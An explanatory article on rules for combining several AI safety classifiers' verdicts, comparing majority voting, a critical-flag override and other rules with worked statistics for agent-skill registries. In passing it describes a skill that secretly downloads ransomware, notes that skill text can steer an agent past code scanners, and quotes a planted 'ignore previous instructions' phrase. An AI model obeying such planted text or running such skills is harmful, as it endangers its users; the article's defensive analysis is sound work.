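# Combining the verdicts of several AI safety classifiers: when one critical flag overrides the majority

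## What does it mean for one critical flag to override the other classifiers?

A safety classifier is a program, today usually an AI model, that reads an item such as a user's prompt, a chat model's answer or a software package and labels it safe or unsafe. Many systems run several classifiers on the same item because each one misses something, so they need a rule to combine the verdicts into one decision. Under the critical-override rule, one flag of the highest severity blocks the item even when every other classifier labels it safe.

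Suppose a developer uploads a tool that turns images into animated GIFs to a registry from which AI agents download add-ons. The registry runs five classifiers on it. Four return "safe", and the fifth returns "critical" because a script in the package downloads a program from an outside server and runs it. A majority vote would publish the tool, but a critical-override rule would block it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a real demonstration of this kind of attack, in which researchers at Cato CTRL showed in December 2025 that a harmless-looking "GIF Creator" could silently download and run the MedusaLocker ransomware. But legitimate tools also install programs from the internet, and the override could block one that the other four classifiers had correctly judged safe.

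Add-ons of this kind are called agent skills. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in plain language. Scripts and reference material are optional. According to Agent Skills, the website of the open standard, an agent reads only names and descriptions at startup. When a task matches a description, the agent loads the full instructions, follows them and runs the bundled code if it needs to. That code runs with the agent's own permissions, as Liu and colleagues point out. A skill can therefore do harm through its code or through text that steers the agent, and a virus scanner that is good at finding harmful code can miss harmful text.

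### What a classifier takes in and puts out

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model, a classifier that screens what goes into and comes out of a chat model. Its input is one string containing a list of questions with their possible labels, followed by the text to check. The model scores each label between 0 and 1. When only one label can apply, such as safe or unsafe, it picks the one with the highest score. When several can apply at once, as with its 14 categories of harm, it assigns every label whose score reaches a threshold of 0.5.

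Some classifiers also grade severity. For example, the skill registry ClawHub labels its findings Info, Low, Medium, High or Critical (*Security Audits*). A flag is a verdict of unsafe at any severity, and a critical flag is one at the highest severity on the classifier's scale.

A classifier can miss a real threat or flag a harmless skill. We can define the measures with a table of invented counts. Suppose a registry checks 10,000 skills, of which 100 are real threats.

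| | Real threats | Harmless skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Labelled safe | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- The miss rate is the share of real threats that get through: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are real threats: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
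- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real threats: 90 of 585, or about 15%.

The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless skill in twenty, but more than five in six of its flags here are for harmless skills because the base rate of threats is low. If 1,000 of the 10,000 skills were threats and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would flag 900 threats and 450 harmless skills, and precision would rise to 67%.

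Many studies give recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Liu and colleagues report 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall for their skill detector, measured against hand-assigned labels, so it missed 17.5% of the vulnerable skills. The precision figure would not hold in a registry where threats are rarer than in that sample. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry's verdict was "malicious" for 206 of the 67,453 ClawHub skills in its snapshot, or 0.3%, but that verdict came from an automated review, so the true share is uncertain.

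### Five ways to combine the verdicts

Let *n* be the number of classifiers, *f* the number that flag the item and *c* the number that raise a critical flag. The table lists the rules from most lenient to strictest and applies each to three sets of verdicts from five classifiers.

| Rule | Blocks when | 1 critical, 4 safe | 2 medium, 3 safe | 1 low, 4 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity to block | *f* = *n* | allow | allow | allow |
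| Majority | *f* > *n*/2 | allow | allow | allow |
| Minority veto (here two objections) | *f* ≥ *k*, with *k* below *n*/2 | allow | block | allow |
| Critical override | *c* ≥ 1, or *f* > *n*/2 | block | allow | allow |
| Any flag | *f* ≥ 1 | block | block | block |

The order is only partial, because a minority veto and a critical override each block some items that the other allows. The veto depends only on how many classifiers flag an item, while the override also blocks an item on a single flag if that flag is critical. Both block everything that a majority would block, and the any-flag rule blocks everything that either of them would. With the same classifiers and thresholds, moving from majority to critical override therefore cannot raise the miss rate or lower the false positive rate. How much each rate changes depends on the classifiers.

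The word "unanimity" can be misleading here, because some designs require it for approval. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that manage wireless networks, in which an action passes only if every verifier approves. A single veto rejects the action, and any other mix of votes goes to a person. This is close to a critical override, with the veto replacing the critical flag and human judgement replacing the majority.

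Designers have sound reasons both for requiring more than one classifier to agree and for letting a single flag decide. In *Cross-Model Security Testing for AI-Generated Code*, Vaughan (2026) has three language models audit a change to a program and blocks the change only if at least two flag it, since a single flag might be a false positive. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a set of checks around a chat model, blocks as soon as any one check returns its danger verdict, on the grounds that averaging scores dilutes an isolated signal. For example, four scores of 0.05 and one of 0.95 average 0.23, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the high score doesn't change the outcome.

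### The rule as a procedure

A working version of the critical override also has to deal with classifiers that time out, crash or return something unreadable.

```
decide(item, classifiers):
    flags  = 0
    silent = 0
    for each classifier in classifiers:
        verdict = run(classifier, item)
        if verdict is "critical":             return BLOCK
        if verdict is missing or unreadable:  silent = silent + 1
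        else if verdict is not "safe":        flags  = flags + 1
    if flags > (number of classifiers) / 2:   return BLOCK
    if silent > 0:                            return HOLD
    return ALLOW
```

HOLD means that the item waits for another attempt or for a person. A missing verdict matters more under the critical override than under a majority vote. If four of five classifiers return "safe" and the fifth returns no verdict, the majority is "safe" regardless. Under the override, the missing verdict could have been a critical flag that decided the case alone, so the four "safe" verdicts aren't enough to clear the item.

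The handling of classifiers that fail to answer follows *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), which describes a related design called "Fail-Safe Union". In its example, fixed rules and a language model both screen a payment, each can vote to release, hold or block it, and the strictest verdict wins. A source that fails to answer counts as a vote to hold. *Hybrid AI Patterns* traces the idea to "deny overrides", an access-control rule by which one applicable refusal beats any number of permissions. Fail-Safe Union is stricter on lesser flags than the critical override, because one vote to hold is enough to hold the payment, whereas a medium flag under the critical override needs a majority.

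Handschuh and colleagues also allow a softer variant, in which the rules alone decide when a model call fails. It suits cases where holding everything during an outage would do more harm than letting through what the rules miss. The design fails if a missing verdict counts as approval, and they report a comparison system that recorded an unreachable judge as "yes". The same convention is harmless in statistics, and Koc and colleagues count error and missing statuses as non-positive when they measure how often scanners agree. But a registry that did so when deciding what to publish would let items past any scanner that was down.

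### Three places to lean towards caution

Designers can make a system favor security by adjusting each classifier's threshold, the weight of each vote, or the rule that combines the votes.

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it flag more, so it misses fewer threats but raises more false alarms. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the settings customers can choose for the filters on Gemini models, which can block from the "low" level upwards, from "medium" upwards, or only at "high". Thresholds also affect the override. If a classifier calls half of its findings critical, the critical-override rule works almost like the any-flag rule.

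Weighted voting gives a trusted classifier more than one vote. Playbooks' *consensus-voting*, a community-written skill for groups of agents, includes an example of a security agent with a weight of 3.0. That agent would still lose to four classifiers of weight 1, with three of the seven votes. It would need a weight above 4 to outvote them, but then its "safe" verdict would also overrule four flags. An override avoids this because it lets a critical flag block content the other classifiers would allow, without letting a "safe" verdict release content they would block.

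The rule for combining verdicts can change without any change to the classifiers. GLiGuard combines several verdicts from a single model. It classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe, by category of harm, and by whether it uses a known jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. A harm or jailbreak result other than "benign" can turn "safe" into "unsafe", but never the reverse. Zaratiana and colleagues tested the two overrides separately and kept only the one based on harm categories as their default. On prompts, it raised F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by an average of 0.7 points, with a gain of 4.3 on a benchmark of plainly harmful requests and a loss of 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. These overrides ignore severity, whereas Tessl's *multi tool finding triage*, a community-written skill that merges the reports of several security scanners, blocks by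 default on critical findings that nobody has waived. In its sample report, two such findings out of 47 are enough to block.

### Severity is not confidence

"Critical" can mean that the harm would be very great if the threat were real, or that the classifier is nearly certain. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with two example sentences. "The robot punched me" might have the higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider "The robot slashed me up" more severe. The interface described there blocks content based on probability alone.

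Google Cloud reports both a probability and a severity. In its sample output, a response scores 0.95 for probability of dangerous content ("high") and 0.43 for severity ("medium"). This response raises a critical flag if "critical" means the top level of probability, but not if it means the top level of severity. Two engineers who implement "block on any critical verdict" could therefore build systems that disagree on the same response. Google's own products also differ, since the programming interface on its cloud platform uses both scores by default and the web console uses only probability.

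Severity labels can also carry no information about confidence. Liu and colleagues fixed a severity for each of 14 patterns before scanning any skills, then graded each skill by its most severe pattern. Deliberately obscured code is always rated "high", whether the detector found a clear case or a doubtful one. An override based on such labels passes the detector's false positives through to the final decision. ClawHub partly guards against this by hiding low-confidence findings from its public summary.

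In registries, a high risk score may instead mean that a skill is powerful. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the login token already on the computer. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for skills, gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry's verdict was "clean" because the skill does openly what it claims to do. ClawHub therefore shows a risk level, which measures how much a skill could do, separately from an audit status, which indicates how the user should react. A rule that blocked skills on the risk score alone would block this legitimate tool because of the capabilities that make it useful.

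### Where such combinations run

Classifiers around chat models check the user's prompt before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it. *Cognitive Firewall* has checks at both points, and if the first check finds the prompt dangerous, the system saves computation by not generating a reply.

Classifiers that monitor AI agents judge actions or messages. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a set of safeguards for groups of cooperating agents, has four outcomes: allow, return feedback so that the agent can correct itself, ask the user for confirmation, and block. When safeguards disagree, the most restrictive outcome applies. One safeguard can therefore block an action that all the others allow, while a milder objection leads only to feedback or a request for confirmation.

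ClawHub, a registry that decides which skills other people's agents may install, began with something close to a one-scanner override. OpenClaw, which runs the registry, announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill with a language model, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February. The registry would automatically approve benign skills, attach a warning to suspicious ones and instantly block malicious ones. According to its documentation, ClawHub now treats VirusTotal's results as one input to its own review, along with SkillSpector's findings, the skill's stated purpose and the permissions it declares. In one case that Koc and colleagues list, the registry had graded a skill only as suspicious, pending review by a person, although the skill had a VirusTotal detection and its text contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions".

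## How do the rules compare on missed threats and false alarms?

How much a registry gains or loses by replacing a majority vote with the critical override depends on how often each classifier errs and how often several err on the same item. The simplest assumption is that the classifiers are independent within each group, meaning that among threats, or among harmless items, knowing one classifier's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, so this section also gives bounds that hold without this assumption.

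The running example has five classifiers with identical, invented error rates.

| Verdict of one classifier | On a threat | On a harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flag | 40% | 0.1% |
| Lesser flag | 40% | 1.9% |
| Safe | 20% | 98% |

Each classifier misses 20% of threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless items. Real classifiers can have similar rates. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), the language model gpt-4o-mini flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts (84%) and 0.7% of 1,000 benign ones. With so few adversarial prompts, the true detection rate could be as low as 71%.

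### Counting flags

Under the any-flag rule, a threat gets through only if every classifier misses it, and a harmless item passes only if every classifier labels it safe. Let *mᵢ* be the miss rate of classifier *i* and *fᵢ* its false positive rate (without a subscript, *f* still means the number of flags). If the classifiers are independent, the probabilities multiply:

```
miss rate           = m₁ × m₂ × ... × mₙ
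false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × ... × (1 − fₙ)
```

In the example, the any-flag rule misses 0.2⁵ = 0.03% of threats and blocks 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of harmless items.

The any-flag rule is the simplest case of *k*-out-of-*n* voting, which blocks an item when at least *k* of *n* classifiers flag it. Here *k* is 1. Engineers have long combined sensor readings this way. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) calls the any-flag rule "OR" and the rule that blocks only when all classifiers flag an item "AND". If the detectors are independent and equally good, and each reports only yes or no, counting the detections works as well as a more elaborate rule.

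When every classifier flags an item with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* flags is

```
P(at least k flags) = sum over j from k to n of  C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)
```

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* classifiers flag the item. Setting *p* to 0.02 gives the false positive rate. Setting it to 0.8 gives the share of threats that the system catches, and the miss rate is the remainder. For a majority of five, *k* is 3:

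```
misses          = 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³
                = 0.00032 + 0.0064 + 0.0512                  = 5.8%
false positives = 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵
                = 0.000078                                   = 0.008%
```

The same formula covers every other value of *k*.

| Flags needed to block | Threats missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
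| 1 (any flag) | 0.03% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.38% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.00008% |
| 5 (unanimity to block) | 67% | 0.0000003% |

Requiring two or three flags results in fewer missed threats and fewer false alarms than using a single classifier. The any-flag rule produces almost five times as many false alarms as a single classifier, and rules that require four or five flags miss more threats than a single classifier.

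### Calculating the override

The override treats critical and lesser flags differently, so the calculation has to distinguish three outcomes for each classifier (a critical flag, a lesser flag or no flag). With five classifiers, an item passes only if none raises a critical flag and at most two raise a lesser one. The probability that an item passes is therefore the sum of the probabilities of getting zero, one or two lesser flags and no critical flags.

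| Verdicts that let the item pass | Probability for a threat | Probability for a harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 safe | 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 | 0.98⁵ = 0.90392 |
| 1 lesser flag, 4 safe | 5 × 0.4 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00320 | 5 × 0.019 × 0.98⁴ = 0.08762 |
| 2 lesser flags, 3 safe | 10 × 0.4² × 0.2³ = 0.01280 | 10 × 0.019² × 0.98³ = 0.00340 |
| Total | 0.01632 | 0.99494 |

The override therefore misses 1.6% of threats. It blocks the harmless items that don't pass, which is 1 − 0.99494, or 0.51%. Out of 10,000 threats and 10,000 harmless items, the three rules do as follows:

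| Rule | Threats missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 579 | 1 |
| Critical override | 163 | 51 |
| Any flag | 3 | 961 |

In a registry with 100 threats among 10,000 skills, switching from majority to override would stop about four more threats and block about 49 more harmless skills. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with a blocked harmless skill.

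### Why the override lies between the other two

Most of the threats that the majority rule misses drew exactly two flags. Half of all flags on threats are critical, so three in four of these threats have at least one critical flag. The override catches those, along with half of the threats that drew a single flag, which removes 72% of the majority rule's misses.

On harmless items, one flag in twenty is critical. Nearly all of the any-flag rule's false alarms are on items that only one classifier flagged, so the override rule raises about one-twentieth as many false alarms.

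The override's false positive rate depends almost entirely on how often classifiers wrongly call something critical. The chance of at least one critical flag on a harmless item is 1 − 0.999⁵ = 0.499%, and majorities of lesser flags add only 0.007 percentage points. If the share of harmless items that each classifier calls critical rose from 0.1% to 1%, while its total flag rate stayed at 2%, the override would block 4.9% of harmless items. If that share fell to 0.01%, the override would block 0.06%.

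Increasing the number of independent classifiers from five to nine reduces the majority rule's misses to 2.0% and makes its false positives negligible. Under the override rule, misses fall to 0.15%, but false positives rise to 0.90% because each new classifier can block an item on its own. A registry that keeps adding scanners therefore needs each one to raise critical flags less often.

### Voting in industrial protection systems

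Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems choose between similar rules. Under one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can shut a plant down, so the plant stays protected if one sensor fails to react, but either sensor can also stop production for no reason. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the rate of these spurious trips as twice that of a single sensor. Under two-out-of-three voting, one faulty sensor cannot stop the plant, so most of the remaining spurious trips come from failures that affect several sensors at once. If 5% of failures were of that kind, the spurious trip rate would be about a twentieth of a single sensor's. According to the refining magazine PTQ (2024), two-out-of-three voting reduces both missed emergencies and spurious trips compared with a single sensor, but is no better than one-out-of-two at responding to real emergencies. With the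 classifiers of the running example, one-out-of-two would miss 4% of threats and block 4% of harmless items, while two-out-of-three would miss 10.4% and block 0.12%. Ye treats spurious trips as a safety problem as well as an expense, because operators who lose trust in a protection system may bypass it.

### Bounds without independence

The any-flag rule's false positive rate is lowest when the classifiers wrongly flag the same harmless items as often as possible, and it then equals the largest *fᵢ*. If no two classifiers ever wrongly flag the same item, the rate reaches its maximum, the sum of the *fᵢ*. In the example, these limits are 2% and 10%, so the 9.6% rate under independence is close to the worst case. The miss rate is much less certain, because the any-flag rule misses 0.03% of threats if the classifiers miss them independently but 20% if all five miss the same ones.

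A counting argument limits the share of harmless items that majority voting can block. The average harmless item receives 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 wrong flags. If a share *x* of harmless items receives at least three flags each, those items contribute at least 3*x* to the average, so *x* cannot exceed 0.1/3, or 3.3%. In general, *k*-out-of-*n* voting blocks at most *n* × *f*/*k* of harmless items when each classifier wrongly flags a share *f*. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) uses this argument for combining statistical estimates, and it applies directly here. The paper also describes the worst case for a majority, in which either all the classifiers are right or a bare majority is wrong. On threats, the same pattern produces a miss rate of 33%, which is worse than the 20% of a single classifier.

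The argument also works for the override if a critical flag counts as three points, a lesser flag as one, and three points block the item. A harmless item then averages 5 × (3 × 0.001 + 0.019) = 0.11 points, so the override blocks at most 0.11/3, or 3.7%, of harmless items.

| Rule | Misses if independent | Possible range of misses | False positives if independent | Possible range of false positives |
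|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5.8% | 0–33% | 0.008% | 0–3.3% |
| Critical override | 1.6% | 0–33% | 0.51% | 0.1–3.7% |
| Any flag | 0.03% | 0–20% | 9.6% | 2–10% |

The ranges are too wide to use for choosing a rule. To find its own miss rate, a registry has to measure how often its classifiers miss the same threats.

### A second, stricter threshold

Some classifiers derive their severity labels from a single score, raising an ordinary flag above one threshold and a critical flag above a higher one. The override then blocks an item if either an any-flag vote at the higher threshold or a majority vote at the lower one would block it.

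In the example, the strict vote alone would miss 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of threats and the majority vote alone 5.8%. Together they miss only 1.6%, because each catches many threats that the other misses. For example, only the majority vote catches a threat that three classifiers rate mildly suspicious and none rates alarming, while only the strict vote catches one that a single classifier rates alarming and the rest rate harmless.

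In *Soft Combination and Detection for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks*, Ma, Zhao and Li (2008) proposed a rule similar to the override for radios that borrow a licensed frequency band and must detect when its owner transmits. Three thresholds divide each radio's energy reading into four regions. In the version they simulated, a reading scores 0, 1, 2 or 4 points depending on its region, and a total of at least four across the radios counts as a detection. One reading in the top region is enough, as are two in the next region or four in the one below. With four radios and the same overall false alarm rate, this scheme detected the owner more often than an any-flag rule with one threshold.

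Ma and colleagues also searched for the best thresholds. When they allowed a false alarm rate of 5%, noise that passed the lowest threshold reached the top region one time in 40. At a rate of 0.5%, it did so one time in 200. Readings that could decide alone therefore had to be rarer when fewer false alarms were allowed. In the running example, the ratio is one in 20.

*A Novel Two-stage Entropy-based Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Scheme with Two-bit Decision* (Zhao, 2011) gives strong readings less power. A confident detection counts +2, a hesitant detection +1, a hesitant all-clear −1 and a confident all-clear −2. The system reports a signal if the sum is positive. One confident detection can't outvote four all-clears, even if all four are hesitant. Under this scheme, the registry would have published the GIF tool that only one of five classifiers flagged as critical.

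### Lower thresholds instead of an override

The earlier table already contains a rule that beats the override in this example. Blocking on any two flags misses 0.67% of threats and blocks 0.38% of harmless items, against 1.6% and 0.51% for the override. The two rules disagree on only two combinations of verdicts:

| Verdicts | Override | Two flags needed | Share of threats | Share of harmless items |
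|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 critical, 4 safe | block | allow | 0.32% | 0.46% |
| 2 lesser, 3 safe | allow | block | 1.28% | 0.34% |

For classifiers like these, the two-flag rule does better because two lesser flags are stronger evidence of a threat than a lone critical flag. They occur in a larger share of threats and a smaller share of harmless items.

A majority rule can also catch more threats if each classifier's threshold for flagging is lowered. Each classifier could flag 8.3% of harmless items, about four times as many as before, and the majority's false positive rate would be no higher than the override's 0.51%. The majority would also match the override's miss rate if the lower threshold raised each classifier's detection rate from 80% to 87.4%.

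Whether it would do so depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of harmless items follow one bell curve and those of threats follow another. The example's two thresholds then determine both curves. The average threat scores 2.85 standard deviations above the average harmless item, and the scores of threats are slightly less spread out. We can now compare the rules by setting thresholds so that each rule blocks 0.51% of harmless items.

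| Rule | Each classifier flags, of harmless items | Each classifier flags, of threats | Threats the system misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 0.10% | 40% | 7.7% |
| Critical override | 2% (0.1% critical) | 80% (40% critical) | 1.6% |
| Two flags needed | 2.3% | 82% | 0.48% |
| Majority | 8.3% | 94% | 0.20% |

The override misses far fewer threats than an any-flag rule with the same false positive rate, which agrees with the radio simulations. But a majority vote with lower thresholds misses only an eighth as many threats as the override. A designer who has five equally capable, independent classifiers and can change their thresholds would do better to lower them and keep the majority vote.

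Many registries can't lower the thresholds, because an outside scanner may return only a finished label. The comparison also assumes that every classifier is equally likely to recognise every threat. That assumption fails when only one of the five can detect an attack, such as a harmful script in a skill when the other four read only the skill's description. Those four flag the skill no more often than they would a harmless one. The majority rule with lowered thresholds catches only 3.5% of these attacks, since at least two of the four must flag the skill by chance. The two-flag rule catches about 7%. The override catches about 40%, nearly all of them because the one classifier that can detect the attack flags it as critical.

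## When is one critical flag worth more than several all-clears?

With five equally capable classifiers, the critical override did worse than a rule requiring any two flags. But it caught far more of the attacks that only one classifier could recognise. Both results depend on how strong the evidence from each verdict is. We can measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the verdict occurs on threats than on harmless items. The table gives the ratios for the running example, where an all-clear is a verdict of "safe".

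| Verdict | On a threat | On a harmless item | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flag | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 5.99 |
| Lesser flag | 40% | 1.9% | 21.1 | 3.05 |
| All-clear | 20% | 98% | 0.204 | −1.59 |

A verdict multiplies the odds that an item is a threat by its likelihood ratio. If one item in 1,000 is a threat, the odds start at 1 to 999. A critical flag raises them to 400 to 999, a probability of 29%, and each independent all-clear then divides them by 4.9. The natural logarithms of 400 and 4.9 are 5.99 and 1.59, so one critical flag cancels about 3.8 all-clears, which means it outweighs three but not four.

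No way of ranking the evidence does better than ranking it by likelihood ratio. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved this for a choice between two fully specified hypotheses in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Suppose one rule blocks exactly those combinations of verdicts whose ratio exceeds some cutoff, and a rival rule has the same false positive rate. The two rules must then block equally many harmless items that the other lets through. But the combinations that only the ratio rule blocks have higher ratios than those that only the rival blocks, so the ratio rule catches at least as many threats.

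The proof doesn't determine where to put the cutoff. Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's old problem of how many judges on a court should have to vote guilty to convict a prisoner. They thought the answer depended on the consequences of each error, such as how harsh the punishment is and how dangerous released criminals are. They left that judgement to the investigator.

### Adding up independent verdicts

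If the classifiers are independent within each group, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, built a rule for combining detectors in this way. It weights each detector's decision by the detector's reliability and compares the total with a threshold. For a classifier with miss rate *m* and false positive rate *f* that returns only "flag" or "safe", the weights are

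```
weight of a flag       = log((1 − m) / f)
weight of an all-clear = log(m / (1 − f))
```

According to Abdelkader and colleagues, this rule is optimal for detectors with fixed settings, independent decisions and known error rates. It is optimal only among rules that use the detectors' reported decisions, so a system with access to their underlying readings might do better.

A flag and an all-clear from the same classifier can have very different weights. For example, if a scanner recognises 40% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, its flag has a weight of 5.99 and its all-clear has a weight of −0.51. An ordinary weighted vote can't represent this difference because it gives each classifier a single weight. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) applies Chair and Varshney's rule to a security task, checking whether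 the person using a phone is its owner. It combines four yes-or-no decisions, one each from writing style, app use, web browsing and location.

A critical flag needs its own weight. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) works out a similar case, in which each sensor also reports whether its reading is confident. The example uses four sensors that each detect 95% of targets and raise false alarms 5% of the time. A reading counts as confident if it is more than 20% above or below the sensor's threshold.

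| What the sensors report | False alarms | Targets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| Decision and confidence | 0.13% | 99.98% |
| Raw readings | 0.1% | 99.98% |

One extra bit per sensor therefore recovered nearly all the information lost by not sending the raw readings. This is a good reason to use severity labels when they reflect confidence, but it doesn't by itself justify an override. The figures of Thomopoulos and colleagues imply a ratio of about 39 for a confident flag and 0.027 for a confident all-clear, so one nearly cancels the other. One confident flag against three confident all-clears would leave the evidence more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of "no target". The critical flag counts for more in the running example because those classifiers miss a fifth of all threats, so their all-clears are weaker evidence.

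### Adding the costs

The cutoff that Neyman and Pearson left open depends on the base rate and on the harm done by each kind of error. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) recommends choosing the action with the least expected harm, even if that means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

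In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud exceeds 3.8%, but a $50 payment only once it exceeds 23%.

A "critical" label affects the likelihood ratio if it means that the classifier is nearly certain, and the cost ratio if it means that the harm would be very great. The cost ratio is the harm of one missed threat divided by the harm of one false block. A label that only describes potential harm can justify blocking on weak evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

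If correct decisions cost nothing, a system should block an item when the probability of a threat exceeds 1/(1 + cost ratio). Ling and Sheng (2008) give an equivalent threshold in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. They also point out that base rates and costs are interchangeable. When threats are rare, doubling their share has nearly the same effect on the decision as doubling the cost of a miss.

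### The override condition

Letting an item through risks the cost of a miss, multiplied by the probability that the item is a threat. Blocking it risks the cost of a false block, multiplied by the probability that it is harmless. Blocking is cheaper when the odds of a threat, multiplied by the cost ratio, exceed 1. For a lone critical flag, this gives the override condition:

```
prior odds × ratio of the critical flag × ratios of all the all-clears × cost ratio > 1
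```

The prior odds are the odds before any classifier has run. With one threat in 1,000 items and one critical flag against four all-clears, the calculation is

```
combined ratio    = 400 × 0.204⁴ = 0.69
odds of a threat  = 0.69 / 999   = 1 to 1,440
```

The combined ratio is below 1, so the verdicts together are weak evidence that the item is harmless. They lower the probability that it is a threat from 0.1% to 0.07%. Blocking it is worthwhile only if a missed threat does more than about 1,440 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block wastes $100 of a developer's time, a missed threat would have to do more than $144,000 of damage.

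If 1,000 of a million skills are threats, about three threats and 4,600 harmless skills would each draw one critical flag and four all-clears. A registry that blocks all of them would block 1,440 harmless skills for every threat it stops.

A ransomware infection that spreads through a popular skill could easily do that much damage, so the cost ratio isn't absurd. But it is a demanding requirement for a rule that applies to every skill, including those that could do little harm. The base rate matters just as much. If one skill in 100 were a threat, a cost ratio of 143 would be enough, but at one in 10,000 the ratio would have to be about 14,400.

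### What the lone flag adds to a majority vote

At a base rate of one in 1,000, the critical override as a whole does better than a majority vote once a missed threat is more than about 120 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on lone critical flags is justified only at a much higher ratio. Items with two flags, at least one of them critical, account for 92% of the extra threats that the override catches. Lone critical flags account for the other 8%, but for 93% of the extra false alarms.

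We can therefore find the rule with the lowest expected loss for each relative weighting of misses and false alarms. We rank the possible combinations of verdicts by their likelihood ratios and block those for which blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing.

| Cost ratio | Cheapest rule for the five classifiers |
|---|---|
| 14 to 265 | Block on three flags, or on two if at least one is critical |
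| 265 to 1,440 | Block on any two flags |
| 1,440 to 27,400 | Block on any two flags, or on one critical flag |
| 27,400 to 2.8 million | Block on any flag |

The critical override doesn't appear in the table at any cost ratio, because it blocks on a lone critical flag (combined ratio 0.69) but not on two lesser flags (3.8). To be the best rule at some cost ratio, it would need a critical flag and an all-clear together to outweigh two lesser flags, but their combined ratio is 82, compared with 443 for the two lesser flags. Each classifier would have to call fewer than one harmless item in 5,000 critical, instead of one in 1,000, assuming its total flag rate stayed the same.

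If a designer has five interchangeable classifiers and wants one critical flag to be enough, they should therefore add that exception to a rule that requires two flags, not to a majority vote.

### When the other four can't see the threat

The calculation changes if some of the classifiers couldn't have recognised the threat, for example because they read only a skill's description and the harm is in a script. Their all-clears have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they provide no evidence either way. Abdelkader and colleagues state the general principle that a decision equally likely under both hypotheses doesn't help to tell them apart.

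Suppose all the threats are of one kind and the base rate is again one in 1,000. One classifier raises a critical flag, while the other four return "safe". The result depends on how many of those four can recognise this kind of threat.

| How many of the other four can recognise it | Combined ratio | Probability of a threat | Cost ratio needed to justify blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.07% | 1,440 |
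| 3 | 3.4 | 0.3% | 294 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 1.6% | 60 |
| 1 | 82 | 7.6% | 12 |
| 0 | 400 | 29% | 2.5 |

In the last row, the flag is still wrong more often than right, but blocking is justified if a miss is at least 2.5 times as bad as a false block. Among a million skills that include 1,000 threats of this kind, the specialist would raise a lone critical flag on about 370 threats and 920 harmless skills.

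In practice, a registry faces a mixture and doesn't know in advance which kind of threat it is looking at. Suppose that only one particular classifier can recognise 1% of threats, while all five can recognise the rest. If that classifier raises a lone critical flag, the combined ratio is a weighted average:

```
0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 400 = 4.7
```

The cost ratio needed falls from 1,440 to about 213. If 10% of threats were of the specialist kind, it would fall to 25. A small share of such threats has a large effect because ordinary threats usually draw several flags, so a threat that draws only one is quite likely to be a kind the other classifiers can't recognise.

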